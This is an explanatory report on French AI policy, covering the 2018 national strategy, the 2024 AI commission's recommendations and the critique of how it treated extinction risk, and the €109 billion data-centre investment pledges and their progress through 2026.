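# Océane Herrero's reporting on Emmanuel Macron's national AI strategy and investment push

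## Océane Herrero's work and the French AI policy she covers

Océane Herrero is a journalist in Paris for POLITICO who has covered artificial intelligence since 2023. Since then, AI has become one of the most visible parts of French economic policy. France launched its national AI strategy in 2018 to support research, training, industry and adoption, and successive governments have revised it. In March 2024 an expert commission proposed a larger effort, and in February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion in private investment aimed at making France a hub for data centres.

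### Herrero's career and documented work

Herrero graduated in journalism from ESJ Lille and also studied in Toulouse and Nottingham. According to a 2023 speaker biography from Les Rencontres Économiques, an annual economics conference in Aix-en-Provence, she started at the regional newspaper Sud Ouest in La Rochelle, did an apprenticeship at L'Opinion, and freelanced for Le Monde's magazine, Slate and L'Express, among others. At the national daily Le Figaro, she reported on business and economics, with a particular interest in technology companies. By 2023 she was working on Paris Influence, POLITICO's lobbying newsletter. When the conference updated her biography in 2025, she was covering AI, platform regulation and start-ups.

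Herrero's book, *Le Système TikTok*, subtitled "how the Chinese platform shapes our lives" in French, came out in April 2023 with Éditions du Rocher. On 23 April 2025, she explained under oath how she had researched it to a National Assembly inquiry into TikTok's psychological effects on minors. According to the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 4* (2025), she began writing in 2022, when people who followed social media from a distance found the subject slightly frivolous. She consulted users, psychologists and TikTok managers, though the company sent only written and rather formulaic answers. She also interviewed several people who moderated content for the French market. One watched more than ten live streams at a time, looking for minors and violence, and another checked about a hundred videos an hour for cigarettes and alcohol.

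The inquiry's rapporteur, Laure Miller, asked whether anyone could regulate a platform that has no interest in changing. Herrero replied that advertisers provide a substantial part of TikTok's revenue and that some had left X after it loosened its moderation rules, so TikTok has a financial reason to protect its image. She did not think this incentive had worked very well, because many of the company's commitments remained intentions and videos promoting eating disorders were very easy to find. She also asked what the grounds for a measure against TikTok would be. The Americans' main concern was the link with China, which a forced sale would remove. If the problem is harm to minors, she asked, should TikTok be the only target when so many competitors have copied its endless vertical feed and its recommendation algorithm?

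Herrero declined to predict TikTok's long-term effects on children's brains because she is not a psychologist. She also would not estimate what the platform now pays creators, because she had not discussed pay with any of them recently. She mentioned generative AI once, recalling a girl of about six in China watching a partly AI-generated video about the most violent deaths in history.

Herrero's documented public appearances on AI are as a moderator. On 5 July 2024 she chaired a half-hour debate, Les Rencontres Économiques' *AI, reconciling virtual and real worlds* (2024), between Matthieu Courtecuisse, the head of the consultancy Sia Partners, and Élisabeth Moreno, president of Ring Africa. Exactly a year later she chaired an hour-long session, Les Rencontres Économiques' *AI, the Next Frontier of Productivity* (2025), on how much growth AI can bring and whether it will come at the expense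 of jobs. Courtecuisse took part again, with another company founder, a lawyer and the deputy chief executive of Huawei France. The economist Philippe Aghion, who had co-chaired the government's AI commission, coordinated the session. The organisers published her role in both events but none of her words, so neither is evidence of what she thinks of French policy. This account does not draw on the text of her POLITICO articles, so it is no basis for judging their accuracy or slant.

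### The national strategy since 2018

Work on the strategy began in September 2017, four months after Macron's election. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, to lead a six-month mission. Villani's report, *For a Meaningful AI*, lists six people from public bodies who worked with him: a researcher from INRIA, the national computer science institute; four staff of the French Digital Council, which advises the government; and an engineer from the defence procurement agency.

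Their proposals suited the AI of the time, which was mostly specialised systems, such as programs that read medical scans or steered vehicles. Villani advised France to concentrate on health, transport, the environment and defence, where the state already held data or wrote the rules. He also wanted new research institutes, a supercomputer for AI and much better pay for young researchers, whom American companies were hiring away.

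Macron adopted much of this on 29 March 2018, when he promised €1.5 billion of public money for AI by 2022. The first phase focused largely on research. The state backed four interdisciplinary institutes, in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse, and in 2019 it installed Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris that academic researchers can use.

The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit*, a page for the February 2025 meeting, makes the 2018 plan look broader than it was by combining it with later policy. It describes a strategy based on research, computing capacity (Jean Zay and a second machine, Alice Recoque) and "massive adoption of AI in the economy". But the European supercomputing programme chose France to host the machine now named Alice Recoque only in 2023, and adoption became a priority mainly in the strategy's second phase.

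The government presented that second phase in November 2021, and it ran from 2022. Its budget was about €2.2 billion over five years, a total that is not comparable with the 2018 figure because it includes co-financing from private partners. Public money came to roughly €1.5 billion, much the same as before, but it was used differently. Training courses took the largest share, and the state put more weight on getting companies and public services to use AI that researchers had already developed. Albert, a later AI model for government employees that the Foreign Ministry also lists among France's assets, is part of this focus on adoption.

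In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. A single general-purpose model could now draft letters, write software and summarise documents, tasks for which firms had previously needed separate systems or had none. This weakened the case for specialising in four sectors, since a few companies, nearly all American, were building models that worked across every sector. *AI* (2024), a report by the experts of the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, describes AI as a technology that goes back to the 1950s and generative AI as a major turning point within it.

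French policy changed accordingly, and in June 2023 Macron promised €500 million to build up a small number of leading AI training and research centres. Mistral, a Paris company that three French researchers had founded that April to build general-purpose models, quickly became the national example. CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »* recounts that in September Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne announced the commission that Aghion would co-chair. Questions that had been secondary in 2018 now came first, especially who would own and pay for the computing capacity (the chips and data centres that train and run the models).

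### Who decides

Macron sets the direction and makes the large announcements himself. For the AI Action Summit, the international meeting in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, he appointed as his personal envoy Anne Bouverot, who had co-chaired the commission with Aghion. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* records that she spoke in that capacity to the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee, at a round table with a director of Google France and a foreign ministry adviser. The circle of people involved is small, since one of the two people who had led the work on what France should do then organised the event at which the president presented his plans to the world.

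A junior minister for AI and digital affairs handles day-to-day policy, but ministers do not stay in the post long. Clara Chappaz, who had run the state's start-up programme, French Tech, held it from September 2024 to October 2025. It then passed to Naïma Moutchou and, within the same year, to Anne Le Hénanff, a member of parliament who had sat on the defence committee. In *Follow the money*, an investigation of who profits from French data centres, Lahaye (2026) quotes Le Hénanff's promise that digital sovereignty "will be my guiding principle". Because the ministers change so often, the presidency has probably had more influence over the strategy than the formal division of tasks suggests.

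Much of the public money comes from France 2030, a €54 billion investment programme that Macron launched in October 2021. It also funds nuclear reactors, hydrogen, batteries and medicines, so AI competes with other industries for the money. The General Secretariat for Investment, which answers to the prime minister, runs the programme and selects projects. For example, the French government's *France 2030* (2025), a press release from the first day of the summit, describes 35 AI projects on social problems that the programme launched in November 2024 under the name "Convergence IA". Bruno Bonnell, then the head of the secretariat, announced their "concrete results" about two months later, which is enough time to build and present a prototype but probably too little to find out whether it works at scale.

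None of these offices controls the €109 billion. The Observatoire des multinationales' *Behind the data center boom in France* (2026) describes the money Macron announced as private-sector investment. The state can help with land, permits and grid connections, but the companies decide whether to build.

### Why AI needs data centres, and data centres need power

A model like the ones behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training begins with random values. The computer reads a passage, predicts the next word or fragment of a word, compares the prediction with the real text, works out how much each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts all of them slightly. It does this over trillions of fragments. A common rule of thumb for the total amount of arithmetic is

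C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of fragments in the training text. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments. C is then 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A specialised chip that manages 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 475 years to get through them. Ten thousand such chips would need about 17 days.

The chips can only do it in 17 days if they work together closely. Each adjustment depends on the one before, so the chips have to exchange results constantly over fast connections. These work best over short distances, so developers prefer to put thousands of chips in one building or on one campus. Using the finished model takes far less arithmetic per request (around 2 × N operations for every fragment it produces), but the requests come from many millions of people, and models that work through a problem at length before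 answering produce many more fragments.

The number of chips determines how much electricity is needed. One chip of the generation that companies were buying in 2023 draws about 700 watts. Nearly all of this power turns into heat, and removing the heat takes more power. Cooling and the chip's share of the server and network might double the total to 1.4 kilowatts. Ten thousand chips need 14 megawatts, and 700,000 need about one gigawatt (GW), or one billion watts, roughly the output of one of France's smaller nuclear reactors. Because the load continues day and night, one gigawatt adds up to 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, around 2% of the electricity France consumes.

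Chips and training methods are becoming more efficient, and in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted a lot of attention by training strong models with comparatively little computing. Some observers concluded that the need for data centres would shrink. *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025), published by the Paris think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques on the day the summit opened, argues that it would not, because the cost of training a model was rising about 2.4-fold a year and companies at the frontier would not start to spend less. At that rate the cost grows almost fourteenfold in three years. The think tank also estimated that Europe had just 4% of the world's computing power for AI, which helps explain why French officials came to see data centres as strategic.

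Not every new data centre in France is built for AI. Aix-Marseille University's *Location of data centers in France* lists cryptocurrencies, cloud services, streaming and industrial automation alongside generative AI as reasons for building them. It also cites growth of about 40% a year, an estimate from Digital Realty, which operates data centres and has an interest in a high number.

The size of individual sites has changed, though. EDF, the state-owned electricity company, has entered exclusive negotiations over a data centre of "several hundred megawatts" on the site of its former power station at Montereau, south-east of Paris. The developer, OpCore, would invest about €4 billion. If the site drew 300 megawatts, it could power about 200,000 chips, based on the figures above. The location makes sense because its grid connection once carried the output of a power station.

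Such places are scarce, so whoever secures them has an advantage over later arrivals. Comte and Crofts, who report on regulation for the news service MLex, write that the French competition authority has warned that access to energy could become a barrier for companies trying to enter the AI market. Mistral's chief executive has also told regulators that effective competition requires sufficient electricity and good-quality data.

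## What the government's AI commission proposed in 2024

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was also one of the 15 experts on the government's AI commission. They had about six months from September 2023 to work out how France could catch up in generative AI, and published their report on 13 March 2024. Its 25 recommendations would cost about €27 billion over five years, far more than the state had spent on AI before.

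### Members and method

The co-chairs were Aghion, who studies innovation, and Bouverot, who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure. Members from companies included Yann Le Cun of Meta, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Luc Julia of Renault and Bernard Charlès of Dassault Systèmes. Cédric O, a former digital minister, had become an adviser to Mistral and one of its shareholders. The commission also included public researchers, a law professor and a trade unionist, Franca Salis-Madinier.

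Fifteen rapporteurs assisted the commission, which held 23 plenary sessions, heard from about 600 experts and stakeholders, and consulted some 7,000 people through Agora, a government app. The members gave the report their "general approval", meaning that a majority supported it but members did not necessarily agree with every line.

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission says that it worked independently of government and parliament and that its members served in a personal capacity. It does not say that it was independent of companies, although Mistral stood to gain from several of the proposals, such as cheaper computing and more investment in start-ups.

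### The diagnosis

The commission argued that France and Europe lagged at nearly every stage of producing AI. One American company had 80% of the world market for designing graphics processors, the main chips for AI. In 2023 Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together bought 400,000 of them, while European firms bought a few thousand. Europe did better in public supercomputers. It had 143 of the world's 500 largest and the United States had 161, but the American machines had more than twice the power.

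Investment was the other large gap. Venture capital investment in AI in 2022 came to $2.8 billion in France and $56.8 billion in the United States. The commission wrote that France invested three or four times less "for comparable wealth" and concluded that it should at least triple its investment. It did not show the calculation. The American economy was about nine times the size of the French one that year, so on these figures the gap relative to GDP is closer to 2.2-fold. That still puts France well behind, but it weakens the case for tripling investment.

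### Growth and jobs

The commission's best-known estimate is that AI could double French growth and add between €250 billion and €420 billion to annual GDP by 2034. It rests on a historical analogy. Digital technology added about 0.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth around 2000, and electricity added about 1.3 points in Europe in the 1920s. The commission assumed that AI would do something similar for ten years, on top of the 1.35% annual growth that France could expect anyway. The extra GDP after ten years is then

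ΔY = Y₀ × [(1 + g + a)¹⁰ − (1 + g)¹⁰]

where Y₀ is GDP at the start, g is expected growth and a is the boost from AI. With a starting GDP of €2.7 trillion, a boost of 0.8 points gives about €253 billion and a boost of 1.3 points about €420 billion, which reproduces the published range. Growth only comes close to doubling in the electricity case, where it rises to 2.65%. In the digital case it reaches 2.15%.

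The width of the range therefore reflects the difference between two older technologies and is weak evidence about AI. The commission did cite direct evidence, such as an American study in which customer service staff became 25% more productive with an AI assistant, but results from one firm do not show what happens to a whole economy. It also expected the boost to end once every company had adopted AI. A lasting increase would require AI to speed up research itself, an effect the commission declined to estimate.

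Aghion was also worried about competition. He said the digital boom in America faded because a few very large companies discouraged new ones from entering the market, and that with AI, those companies are dominant from the start.

The commission studied employment by comparing 321 French companies that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 with 897 that did not, using an annual survey by Insee, the national statistics office. Employment followed the same trend in both groups for three years, then grew faster among the adopters, mainly because they created new jobs. However, companies that used AI for administration or marketing cut mid-level administrative and commercial jobs.

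This is reasonable evidence about individual firms, but weaker evidence about the whole labour market. As the commission acknowledged, firms that adopt AI may take customers from competitors, which then cut jobs. The data also end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

The commission also looked at which tasks AI can do. An International Labour Organization study found that 5.1% of jobs had high potential for automation and 13.4% had high potential for improvement by AI. The claim that AI could directly replace only one job in 20 comes from this study. An International Monetary Fund study using a fairly similar method found that about 60% of jobs were highly exposed to AI and that half of those, or 30% of all jobs, had high potential for automation. The two automation estimates differ sixfold, so the answer clearly depends a lot on how researchers classify tasks. The commission still concluded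 that the overall effect on employment would be positive. In the 2025–26 parliamentary session, a round table at the Assemblée nationale, *Effets structurels prévisibles de l'intelligence artificielle sur le marché de l'emploi*, was still discussing whether anyone can anticipate the effects at all. Simon Bunel, one of the commission's rapporteurs, took part.

### Seven priorities and their cost

On 26 March 2024 the co-chairs presented the report to deputies and senators. Bouverot singled out seven recommendations, according to the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024). The costs below come from the matching rows of the commission's budget table.

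| Priority | How it would work | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness and training | Public debates and "AI cafés", combined degrees such as law and AI, retraining for people in work | €1.41 billion |
| Investment in companies | A "France & AI" fund for start-ups and for firms adopting AI | €3.6 billion |
| Computing capacity | Group purchasing, guaranteed use of new computing centres, help with grid connections, a tax credit for renting capacity in France | €1 billion |
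| Personal data | An end to prior authorisation for research on health data; a mandate for the data protection authority, CNIL, to support innovation | €16 million |
| French culture | A platform where AI developers can find cultural archives and negotiate with rights holders | €35 million |
| Public research | An "AI exception" with higher pay and quick answers to researchers' administrative requests | €1.025 billion |
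| Global governance | A diplomatic initiative to found a World AI Organization | €300 million |

The fund would hold €10 billion, with €3 billion from the state and €7 billion from companies. France has no large American-style pension funds, so Aghion wanted its big companies to provide most of the private money. The commission calculated that about €25 million from each of the 250 largest French-controlled firms would nearly cover the €7 billion.

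The commission based its 2024 computing target on the number of companies it hoped to support by 2026. Five would train new general models, with 2,000 chips each. Fifty would adapt existing models, with 200 each, and 1,000 would only use them, with ten each. Each group needs 10,000 chips, so the total is 30,000, drawing 21 megawatts. This is about 2% of a gigawatt, far less than the sites that developers proposed a year later would need. The commission left out the needs of the digital giants, and noted that hosting one or two of their centres would easily double the figure.

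The seven priorities add up to €7.4 billion, a little over a quarter of the plan. They do not include its largest item, €7.7 billion for a European AI chip industry. The commission proposed to support chips for running finished models and for devices such as cars and sensors, where it saw room for newcomers, because it did not want to compete with Nvidia's existing products. Other large sums would go to digital public services (€5.5 billion), health care (€3 billion) and the use of AI by businesses (€2.6 billion).

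Accounts of the total cost differ mostly because of rounding. The table gives €27 billion over five years, and its rows add up to €27.4 billion, or about €5.5 billion a year. The commission rounded this to €5 billion a year in its summary, and at the hearing the deputy Alexandre Sabatou multiplied that figure by five to get €25 billion. Some accounts also give "about €4 billion" a year, which does not match the table.

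The commission described €5 billion a year as 0.3% of public spending, which is correct, since French public bodies spent around €1.6 trillion in 2023. Aghion added that public spending was already due to rise by more than €200 billion over five years, so the government could let AI spending grow faster without cutting anything. The plan would still spend roughly 13 times as much per year as the state had been putting into AI, which Aghion counted as about €3 billion over eight years, or €375 million a year. Part of the increase would pay for general digital infrastructure.

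### Severe risks and global governance

The commission answered "No" to the question "Should we be afraid of AI?" but said people should be vigilant. It sorted the risks into three groups: imperfections such as false or biased answers, malicious use, and systemic risks to society. A diagram lists "critical emergent behavior" among the dangers, but the chapter does not explain what this means or what to do about it.

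On the risk of human extinction, the commission argued that no AI yet surpassed human intelligence in all tasks, "let alone" threatened humanity. It called such prospects hypothetical and wrote that they should not dominate policy, but it still wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to spot new risks.

A later chapter predicts that machines will gradually overtake people in more and more areas, though the timetable is uncertain. The dangers it describes include misinformation, workers who can no longer compete and the concentration of technology in a few hands, but not loss of control over the machines.

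The commission's proposals for global governance were more ambitious. It called for a treaty to create a World AI Organization with the power to set binding standards, including for audits. The organization would also assess the state of knowledge about AI, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. States and intergovernmental bodies would have half the seats. Researchers, companies, public-interest organisations and local territories would share the other half, because the commission thought states alone could not govern a technology that private firms develop. A separate fund of about €500 million a year would pay for public-interest projects such as free AI services and independent research. Under a scheme called "1% AI", large investors in computing would reserve 1% of their capacity for developing countries.

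### The counter-report

The *Counter-Expertise to the AI Commission Report*, a critique written before the Paris summit, accuses the commission of disregarding many AI experts without justification. The summary in circulation is a draft with placeholders for the numbers of supporting experts and organisations, so it doesn't show how much support the critique had. The critique's specific charges can still be checked against the commission's text.

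The commission described a declaration that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This was the statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, but the commission's footnote cites the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in AI training. The commission also counted 60 signatories, when hundreds of people had signed the statement. These are surprising mistakes for 15 specialists to make about one of the most prominent disputes in their field.

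The main charge is only partly right. The commission did explain that it set extinction aside because current systems could not cause it. But the signatories were mostly worried about future systems, which the commission expected to be much more capable. It offered little support for its view that the change would be gradual, and it did not discuss what the signatories feared. Two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had signed the statement. The third, Le Cun, sat on the commission and has long rejected such fears. The commission should have told readers that leading experts disagreed.

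The draft critique exaggerates too. It attributes warnings to both "the majority of AI experts" and "a significant portion" without citing a survey. It alleges a "complete omission" of AI safety, but the commission devoted a chapter to evaluation and discussed having independent teams attack a system to find its flaws. The critique also accuses the commission of "openly manipulat[ing] data" on jobs for citing the International Monetary Fund's 30% figure and then reaching an optimistic conclusion. The commission published that figure, which describes high potential for automation and does not forecast job losses. Its conclusion was more confident than the evidence allowed, but that is less serious than manipulating data.

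The critics had a stronger case about the commission's membership. They objected to conflicts of interest and to the absence of AI safety experts, and none of the 15 members was known mainly for work on catastrophic risk. The critics asked the government to change the membership, consult safety researchers and publish an addendum on the neglected risks.

Nobody at the parliamentary hearing mentioned extinction or loss of control. Stéphane Piednoir, the senator who co-chaired the hearing, wanted "less science fiction" and more action. Members asked about funding, health data, the French language, fraud and deepfakes. Bouverot answered the question about deepfakes by citing watermarks, public education and a new university institute on AI and society. According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, she also regretted not having addressed the environmental impact better, but neither of the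 commission's co-chairs expressed similar regret about severe risks. The parliamentary office that helped organise the hearing took a similar view in its own report at the end of 2024. The Sénat's summary of that report describes AI as a source of "irrational anxieties" as well as excessive expectations.

### What became of the recommendations

At the hearing, the deputy Pierre Henriet asked who would steer the plan. Bouverot returned the question to parliament and suggested the commission might review progress every six months. Aghion hoped for a "national union" behind AI that would survive changes of government. The budget table assigned each recommendation to one or more ministries, but nobody was in charge of the whole plan. It remains unclear how much of the €27 billion the state later spent.

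Some of the commission's diplomatic and safety proposals led to new organizations. The Paris summit did not create a World AI Organization, but governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI there, a public-interest partnership with an initial $400 million. It resembles the fund the commission had proposed, and Martin Tisné, a commission member, helped set it up. Shortly before the summit, the government also created INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security that coordinates existing public bodies. This fits the commission's advice to build up the capacity to evaluate AI without concentrating all oversight in a single authority.

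Computing capacity was the recommendation that Macron pursued most visibly, but he relied mainly on private investors to pay for it.

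## The €109 billion announcement and the data centres behind it

Macron announced the €109 billion on 9 February 2025, the day before the AI Action Summit opened. The sum was about four times the cost of the commission's plan, but companies and investment funds were supposed to supply nearly all of it, in some cases over several years ending in 2030 or 2031.

### Who promised what

Business France's *Make France an AI Powerhouse* (2025), a brochure from the state agency that promotes foreign investment, lists the investors. The sums add up to just under €110 billion if you take the highest figure in each range.

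| Investor | € billion | Purpose | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates and French partners | up to 50 | A 1 GW campus for AI | None given |
| Brookfield (Canada) | 20 | 15 for data centres built by its subsidiary Data4, 5 for related infrastructure such as energy | 2030 for the Data4 part |
| Fluidstack (UK) | 10 | A 1 GW supercomputer | Launch in 2026 |
| Amazon (US) | 6 | Cloud infrastructure | 2031 |
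| Digital Realty (US) | about 6 | Data centres around Paris and Marseille | Mostly built by 2025 |
| Apollo (US) | up to 5 | Long-term finance for energy projects | None given |
| Evroc (Sweden) | up to 4 | A 96 MW data centre in Mougins | 2025 |
| Prologis (US) | 3.5 | A 400 MW project near Paris | 2030 |
| Iliad (France) | 3 | Data centres, chips and research | None given |
| Equinix (US) | about 1.4 | Data centres | None given |
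| Telehouse (Japan) | 0.4 | Space for 25,000 chips | 2026 |
| Sesterce (France) | 0.4 | A data centre in the Drôme | None given |

Mistral and Eclairion, a French data-centre company, are also on the list, but without a sum.

Some of this money came from earlier plans. Amazon had announced its plan in May 2024 and Equinix had announced part of its own in 2022, while Digital Realty was counting work that began in 2020. Together these plans come to about €12 billion.

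The total also depends heavily on two investors. *Who really benefits from the data center boom in France?* (Lahaye, 2026) gives the Emirati plan as €30 billion to €50 billion. Together with Brookfield's €20 billion, that is 46% to 64% of the €109 billion. The 46% is slightly misleading, because if the Emiratis invested only €30 billion, the total would fall to about €90 billion and the two investors' share would be 56%.

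The state contributes too, partly through Bpifrance, the public investment bank, which is a partner in the Emirati campus. Large data centres that meet certain conditions, especially environmental ones, get €10.50 per megawatt-hour off their electricity tax, and those with a steady load at high voltage get €5.70 per megawatt-hour off their network fees. A site that qualified for both and used one gigawatt around the clock would save about €142 million a year.

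### What €109 billion would buy

The Emirati plan implies a price of €30 billion to €50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, €109 billion would pay for roughly 2.2 to 3.6 GW.

The Groupe d'études géopolitiques, the think tank that publishes Le Grand Continent, argued that France needs more data-centre capacity. It cited a projection that American data centres would have 56 GW for AI by 2028 and proposed that France have a tenth of that, or 5 to 6 GW, by the same year because its economy is about a tenth the size. It also set a target of 20 GW for Europe in 2030. The study's summary puts the cost of the French target at €200–250 billion, while the main text gives €250–300 billion. Both are consistent with the think tank's estimate of €40–50 billion per gigawatt, since 5 GW would cost €200–250 billion and 6 GW €240–300 billion.

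On these numbers, the pledges would cover between a third and just over half of the target. I would not put much weight on the target, though, because a country's share of GDP is a poor guide to how much computing its companies will want to buy.

The price per gigawatt is also a rough guide, because the pledges cover different things. Evroc's plan works out at about €42 billion per gigawatt and includes up to 50,000 chips. Prologis's works out at about €9 billion per gigawatt, which probably covers land, buildings and power but leaves tenants to buy the chips.

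### From a pledge to a working data centre

A developer first needs dozens of hectares close to a high-voltage line. In February 2025 the government offered 35 sites totalling 1,200 hectares, at €10 to €100 per square metre. At least 16 were available immediately, and 15 could eventually draw 750 megawatts. Four belonged to EDF and stood near high-voltage stations, so they could connect almost at once. According to Lahaye, the government has since identified 63 sites.

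Permits take longer. The Emirati campus is planned for Fouju, a village of 650 people south-east of Paris, with about a dozen data centres on 70 hectares. CNDP (2026), the national commission for public debate, records a first consultation in October and November 2025. A formal public inquiry ran from 30 April to 30 May 2026, according to an early version of the local authority's project calendar. The later version, Brie des Rivières et Châteaux's *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), lists approval of a revised land-use plan on 23 July, environmental permits on 29 July and a building permit on 28 August.

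Fouju's first phase would take about three years from the announcement, which is quick by French standards. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques estimated that a data centre takes at least five years to set up in France. A law passed in April 2026 should help later projects, since it lets large data centres qualify as "projects of major national interest". For factories, this status already speeds up changes to local planning rules, exemptions from species protection and grid connections. It makes exceptions easier to get, but developers still need permits, so Lahaye's claim that it allows them to bypass environmental and planning regulations seems too strong.

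The grid connection is often the hardest part of building a data centre. RTE, which runs the high-voltage network, offers a fast track that was designed to connect sites of up to 1 GW by 2028 or 2029, and the Fouju developers signed a fast-track contract in January 2026. Data centres also reserve much more power than they use. Sia Partners' *Les data centers, révélateurs des tensions du numérique* (2026) cites RTE figures showing that eight data centres connected since 2016 had contracts for 800 MW but were using 120 MW. The unused 680 MW were unavailable to anyone else, and the energy regulator changed its rules in mid-2025 in response.

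Then the developer needs money, chips and customers, and each depends on the others. Lenders usually want a grid contract and tenants before they commit large sums, while tenants want to know when the power will arrive. Developers tend to buy chips last because chips lose value quickly. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques put the cost of a gigawatt at €15–23 billion with 2023 chips and €40–50 billion with the latest generation, so a two-year delay can change the budget substantially.

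### The nuclear argument

France's main selling point is its electricity. Business France says 95% of it is low-carbon and that generating each kilowatt-hour emits 21.3 grams of CO₂, compared with an EU average of 292. In 2024 France exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported, enough to run about 10 GW of data centres continuously.

Developers have already reserved more than that. Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*, a summary of a National Assembly inquiry that reported in July 2026, puts reservations for data centres at nearly 15 GW, or 24% of the capacity of France's nuclear plants. At full load, the data centres would use about 131 terawatt-hours a year. If they used only 15% of their reservations, as the eight sites in RTE's figures do, they would need about 2.3 GW.

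RTE's forecast is closer to the low end. Lahaye reports that RTE expects data centres to account for up to 4% of French electricity consumption by 2035, roughly 2 to 3 GW of continuous load. The forecast predates SoftBank's plan, which alone would add 3.1 GW by 2031. Either RTE will have to revise the forecast substantially, or much of the announced capacity will arrive late, run well below its limit or never be built.

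The inquiry's rapporteur, the Green deputy Cyrielle Chatelain, accepted that France has enough electricity overall. Chatelain (2026), in *Les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques dans le secteur du numérique*, was more worried about local congestion, where data centres compete for connections with projects that would replace fossil fuels. She also called France's low-carbon electricity mix a bad argument for hosting data centres, partly because it could become an excuse for developing AI without restraint.

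### Where the projects stood in late 2026

The first phase at Fouju has a budget of €8.5 billion, 17% of the €50 billion originally announced, and is due in early 2028. Petitjean (2026), in *MGX, the shady Emirati fund behind France's flagship sovereign data center*, reports that the Abu Dhabi fund MGX controls 70% of the project. The other partners are Mistral, Nvidia and Bpifrance. The environmental permits cover three data centres. According to the local calendar, work starts in September 2026, while archaeological digs continue on 15 hectares until the end of the year. World Construction Network reports that the construction group Eiffage has won the electrical substation contract.

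The size of the whole campus is less certain. The original plan was for 1 GW, and Lahaye puts the eventual capacity at 1.4 GW. *Macron's G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026), a Bloomberg article on Energy Connects, reported in June that the projected capacity had just doubled to 3 GW. The regional environmental authority estimated about 850 MW for the 11 buildings it examined, so most of the expansion is still only planned.

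Brookfield's €20 billion pledge has produced one large named project. Telecompaper's *Data4 confirms EUR 5 bln data centre project in Hauts-de-France* describes a 700-megawatt campus of four data centres at Escaudain, which Data4 unveiled in late 2025 and has now confirmed. The campus accounts for a quarter of the pledge. Lahaye puts Data4's existing capacity in France at 48 megawatts, so the campus would have almost 15 times that.

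Fluidstack dropped its €10 billion project altogether, according to Energy Connects. This removed about 9% of the original total.

SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, was not part of the 2025 announcement. Berthelot (2026), in *SoftBank plans up to €75 billion investment in French AI centers*, reports that the company plans to spend €45 billion on 3.1 GW of capacity at Dunkirk, Bosquel and Bouchain in northern France by 2031. Further sites could bring this to €75 billion and 5 GW. The plan came out of a meeting between Macron and SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, during the president's visit to Japan. A 1.3 GW SoftBank project in France obtained fast-track status in November, according to Eastmoney's one-line news item *软银在法国获得1.3吉瓦数据中心项目的快速通道地位* (2026).

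SoftBank's plan dominated Choose France 2026, the presidency's annual investment summit, but accounts of the total differ. Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, counts more than €110 billion for AI and data centres alone, with about 10 GW of capacity. Stanciuc (2026), in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*, gives €93 billion for the summit. Chang treats SoftBank's €75 billion as one pledge for three northern sites, although the firm plan for those sites is €45 billion. Counting only the firm plan would reduce the €110 billion to €80 billion.

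A second French investment event took place on 23 November. Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026) reports 273 projects worth €42.5 billion across all sectors, of which only €14.9 billion was new. The largest data-centre plan was a €3 billion joint venture between Orange and the asset manager Morrison. The venture aims for 400 megawatts and will build on sites Orange already has.

Two other large sites are further along than most of these. Mestayer (2026) reports in *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d’euros pour son data center* that the Dutch cloud company Nebius plans to open a site in Béthune at the end of 2026, with total investment reaching €8 billion. Microsoft's €2 billion project in Alsace has passed its public inquiry and now needs the prefect's approval, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft makes progress with EUR 2 bln data centre project in Alsace*.

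| Stage | Projects |
|---|---|
| Running | CloudHQ's 120 MW data centre at Lisses, opened in 2025 |
| Being built or due to have started | Nebius at Béthune; the first phase at Fouju |
| Seeking permits | Microsoft in Alsace |
| Confirmed by the developer | Data4 at Escaudain |
| Announced | SoftBank's three sites, one project with fast-track status; Orange and Morrison; the later phases at Fouju |
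| Abandoned | Fluidstack |

CloudHQ's site was the largest in France when it opened, and it was not on the February 2025 list. Almost two years later, most of the new capacity on that list is still years away.

### Financing and grid delays

The government's best answer to doubts about the money is that investors have followed through. Ten months after the summit, the government had "secured" nearly €90 billion of the €109 billion, according to a La Tribune estimate that Lahaye cites. But the pledges other than the Emirati one add up to only about €60 billion. Unless officials counted new investors, they must have treated some €30 billion of Emirati money as secured when the Fouju campus had neither a grid contract nor a building permit. "Secured" seems to mean that an investor has confirmed a plan, which is still far from spending the money.

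SoftBank raises the most serious doubts. Berthelot reports that it has committed more than $60 billion to OpenAI and has announced vast data-centre projects in the United States. It wanted to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI shares, but some creditors hesitated, and it discussed reducing the loan to as little as $6 billion. Its French plan is phased, so it does not have to find €75 billion at once. Discussing similar doubts in America, the Groupe d'études géopolitiques pointed out that cloud computing flourished despite the dot-com crash. AI may do the same, but that would not help a French town whose investor had run out of money.

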